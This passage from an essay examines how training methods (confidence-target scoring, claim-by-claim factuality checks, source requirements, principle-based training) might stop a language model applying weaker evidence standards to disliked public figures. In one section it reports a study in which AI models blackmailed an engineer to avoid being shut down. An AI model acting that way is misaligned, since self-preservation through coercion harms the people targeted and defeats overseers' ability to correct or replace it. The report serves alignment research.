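|---|---|---|
| 60% | −3 | −39 |
| 95% | +0.5 | −4 |
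| 99.5% | +0.95 | +0.5 |

The stricter rule would prevent more false accusations but also hide more true ones. In the earlier newspaper example, the model would need six independent reports instead of four before stating the accusation against the repeat offender as fact, and nine instead of seven for the politician with the clean record.

Part of the gap could also remain because the model abstains more often about one figure than the other. "No, the senator didn't take the money" counts as an answer, so with t at 0.9 the model should give it only if it is at least 90% sure. If the model puts the chance of guilt at 2% for Quillane and 20% for Grask, it scores best by denying the claim about her and abstaining about him. To prevent this, the scoring should also give a point for "I know of no record of this" when no record exists.

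*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training models with Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule and stating the required confidence in each prompt. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, the model behaved the same way whatever confidence the prompt required. The paper traces this failure to a common training method that compares several answers to the same question by subtracting their average score from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. If half the answers are wrong and half are abstentions, the wrong answers end up at −1 and the abstentions at +1, whether the penalty for a mistake is one point or nine. Leaving out the division preserved the effect of the penalty.

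Training with penalties worked reasonably well. As the required confidence rose from 10% to 90%, a small Qwen3 model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. A larger Qwen3 model came very close to its targets on average across all the questions, but not on SimpleQA Verified, which tests factual knowledge from memory. On that test it missed its targets by an average of 37 percentage points, about the same as a model trained without penalties, though it got a better net score, apparently because it abstained more. Questions about a senator's legal troubles are probably more like those in SimpleQA Verified than like the maths problems in the other tests.

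Very large penalties also make training unstable, because a few heavily penalised mistakes can outweigh everything else the model is learning. To avoid this, He and colleagues gradually shrank all the scores for a strict target by the same factor during training. With t at 0.99, the final scores would be +0.01 for a correct answer and −0.99 for a wrong one, which leaves the best strategy unchanged. But they used only maths problems, with targets up to 0.9 in training and 0.95 in testing, so nobody knows whether the method would work at 0.99.

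### Checking an answer claim by claim

Factuality training is more direct. The model writes several answers to an open question, such as "Who is Senator Grask?" A checker, usually another model with access to reliable records, splits each answer into separate claims and looks them up. The developer rewards the answers that the records support best. This could reduce both fabrications and rumours the model has learned, as long as the checker has the right records.

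The share of claims that are true would be a poor reward because it counts every mistake equally. Suppose one biography contains 19 true claims and an invented fraud conviction, and another contains 18 true claims and two wrong dates. The first is 95% accurate and the second 90%, so the model would learn to prefer the first. If the reward instead added one point for each true claim, subtracted nine for each false damaging claim, and subtracted one for any other mistake, the first biography would score 10 and the second 16.

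The training material also has to be good. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. A developer who uses a weak model to write corrected biographies could do similar damage. Developers can only correct the rumours they know about, and general training in accuracy may not remove the others.

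A good test of the caution gap would help in training models to close it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked on its own to train models against ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. Claude improved scores on public benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. No public benchmark for the caution gap appears to exist yet. A better score on one wouldn't prove that the gap had disappeared from ordinary conversations, because training on a test sometimes improves little besides the test score.

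### A source before an accusation

Developers could also require the model to find and cite a source before it states an accusation. The model would draft its answer, mark every damaging claim and search for evidence. It would state a claim as fact only if a court record or several independent reports supported it. If only one newspaper had made the accusation, the model would attribute it to that paper. If the model found nothing, it would leave the claim out. In training, the reward would depend on whether the cited page supported the claim.

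That last check is crucial because the accusation and its citation can both be false, as Keene and Starbuck allege. The checker would also have to count copies of the same story as one source.

Requiring sources could greatly reduce false accusations and still leave disliked figures worse off than others. Suppose a search finds an apparently credible source for 10% of false accusations against Grask but only 2% of those against Quillane, because Grask has more enemies. If the model requires one source, the gap is eight percentage points. If it requires two, and errors in the sources are independent, the rates fall to 1% and 0.04%. The gap shrinks to about one point, but a false accusation against Grask is now 25 times as likely to meet the requirement as one against Quillane, up from five times.

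The requirement would also hide some real crimes. A leader who controls the courts and the press can prevent any record of a theft. Court records from small towns are often harder to find online than those from capital cities. The model should still be able to attribute an allegation to a named witness or human-rights group without presenting it as proven.

### Training on written principles

Developers can't write an example for every person and accusation, so they might try to teach the model why an unpopular person deserves the same standard of evidence as anyone else. The best evidence for this approach comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

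Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. They then tried training on conversations in which a human faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. This worked as well as a set of temptation examples 28 times as large, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

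To make these conversations, the researchers had Claude invent a dilemma relevant to a section of its constitution, write a reply, and then rewrite the reply to fit the section better. The rewriting mattered most, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% without it and about 1% with it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

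Here, training on principles carried over broadly. Seven months later, however, Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, was more pessimistic. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

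The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on the temptation examples improved the test results but not the results of separate audits. Their success came from particular methods, which they tested mostly on serious misconduct by an AI. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement about alignment training, and one successful set of experiments doesn't disprove it.

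Results from elsewhere are also mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' written rules before the rest of their alignment training. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on the rules in those documents. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about badly behaved AIs tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Whether the documents described good or bad behaviour made little difference on realistic chat and agent tests.

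None of these experiments tested claims about people. A developer could adapt the method by training a model to advise newspaper editors. In one training example, an editor might want to print a thinly sourced accusation because everyone in town hates the mayor, and the model would explain why the paper needs better evidence. The developer would then ask the model about Grask and Quillane, who are not in the training examples. If the model became more careful with both, and equally careful with each, it would have applied the principle beyond its training examples.

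However, written principles can't supply missing facts. A model that has wrongly learned that someone was convicted of a crime could repeat the claim and still be following a rule to report only proven crimes. Principles would therefore work best with factuality training or a source requirement.

### Ways to close the gap

A caution gap of zero isn't enough to show that training worked. The table starts with the invented rates for a model that more readily accepts accusations against disliked figures, then shows four ways to remove the gap. In each cell, the first number is for disliked figures and the second is for liked ones.

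| | False accusations accepted | True accusations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% / 7% | 80% / 70% |
| Careless about everyone | 12% / 12% | 80% / 80% |
| Silent about everyone | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Stricter about disliked figures | 7% / 7% | 70% / 70% |
| Better at judging evidence | 4% / 4% | 80% / 80% |

The careless model is worse for Quillane and no better for Grask. With the silent model, a voter can't even find out that a senator went to prison for fraud. Phan and colleagues' rewards failed in much the same two ways when used alone.

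If the model became stricter about disliked figures, then for every 100 false and 100 true accusations against them, it would repeat five fewer false ones and miss ten more true ones. If repeating a false accusation does nine times as much harm as missing a true one, the change would avoid 45 units of harm and cause ten. With the same weighting, it would do more harm than good if true accusations outnumbered false ones by more than 4.5 to 1.

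This harms voters, among others, and victims whose accounts the model leaves out. The harm is likely to be greater when the accused is powerful, because witnesses may be afraid to speak and newspapers afraid to print. In the Oversight Board's tests, several models already refused more requests to criticise governments that punish criticism, so training that encourages more refusals could make this worse. Better judgement of evidence is the only improvement in the table that avoids such harm, but it is also the hardest to achieve.

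### Equal standards or extra caution?

A model should need as much evidence to state an accusation against Grask as against Quillane. It is less clear whether it should also need more evidence for damaging claims than for flattering ones.

The case for one standard is that a false compliment can mislead people as badly as a false accusation. A voter who believes that a corrupt senator gave his savings to charity may re-elect him. A stricter standard for damaging claims would also make public figures look better than the evidence warrants. Suppose a model could make ten damaging and ten flattering claims about a senator, each 95% likely to be true. With a threshold of 99% for damaging claims and 90% for flattering ones, it would state all ten compliments as fact and none of the accusations, even though nine or ten of the accusations would probably be true.

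Extra caution about damaging claims makes sense because errors in them usually do more harm. Falsely crediting Quillane with an award may embarrass her, but falsely reporting a fraud conviction could end her career. She may also never find out about the false report, and one model can repeat it to thousands of users.

On balance, the case for extra caution seems stronger for flat statements of guilt, as long as the model doesn't stay silent whenever it has doubts. In the example of the 95% claims, it could still tell the voter which newspaper made each accusation, what evidence the paper published and how the senator replied. An unsupported anonymous post wouldn't deserve the same treatment, because repeating a baseless rumour can spread it even when the wording is carefully hedged.
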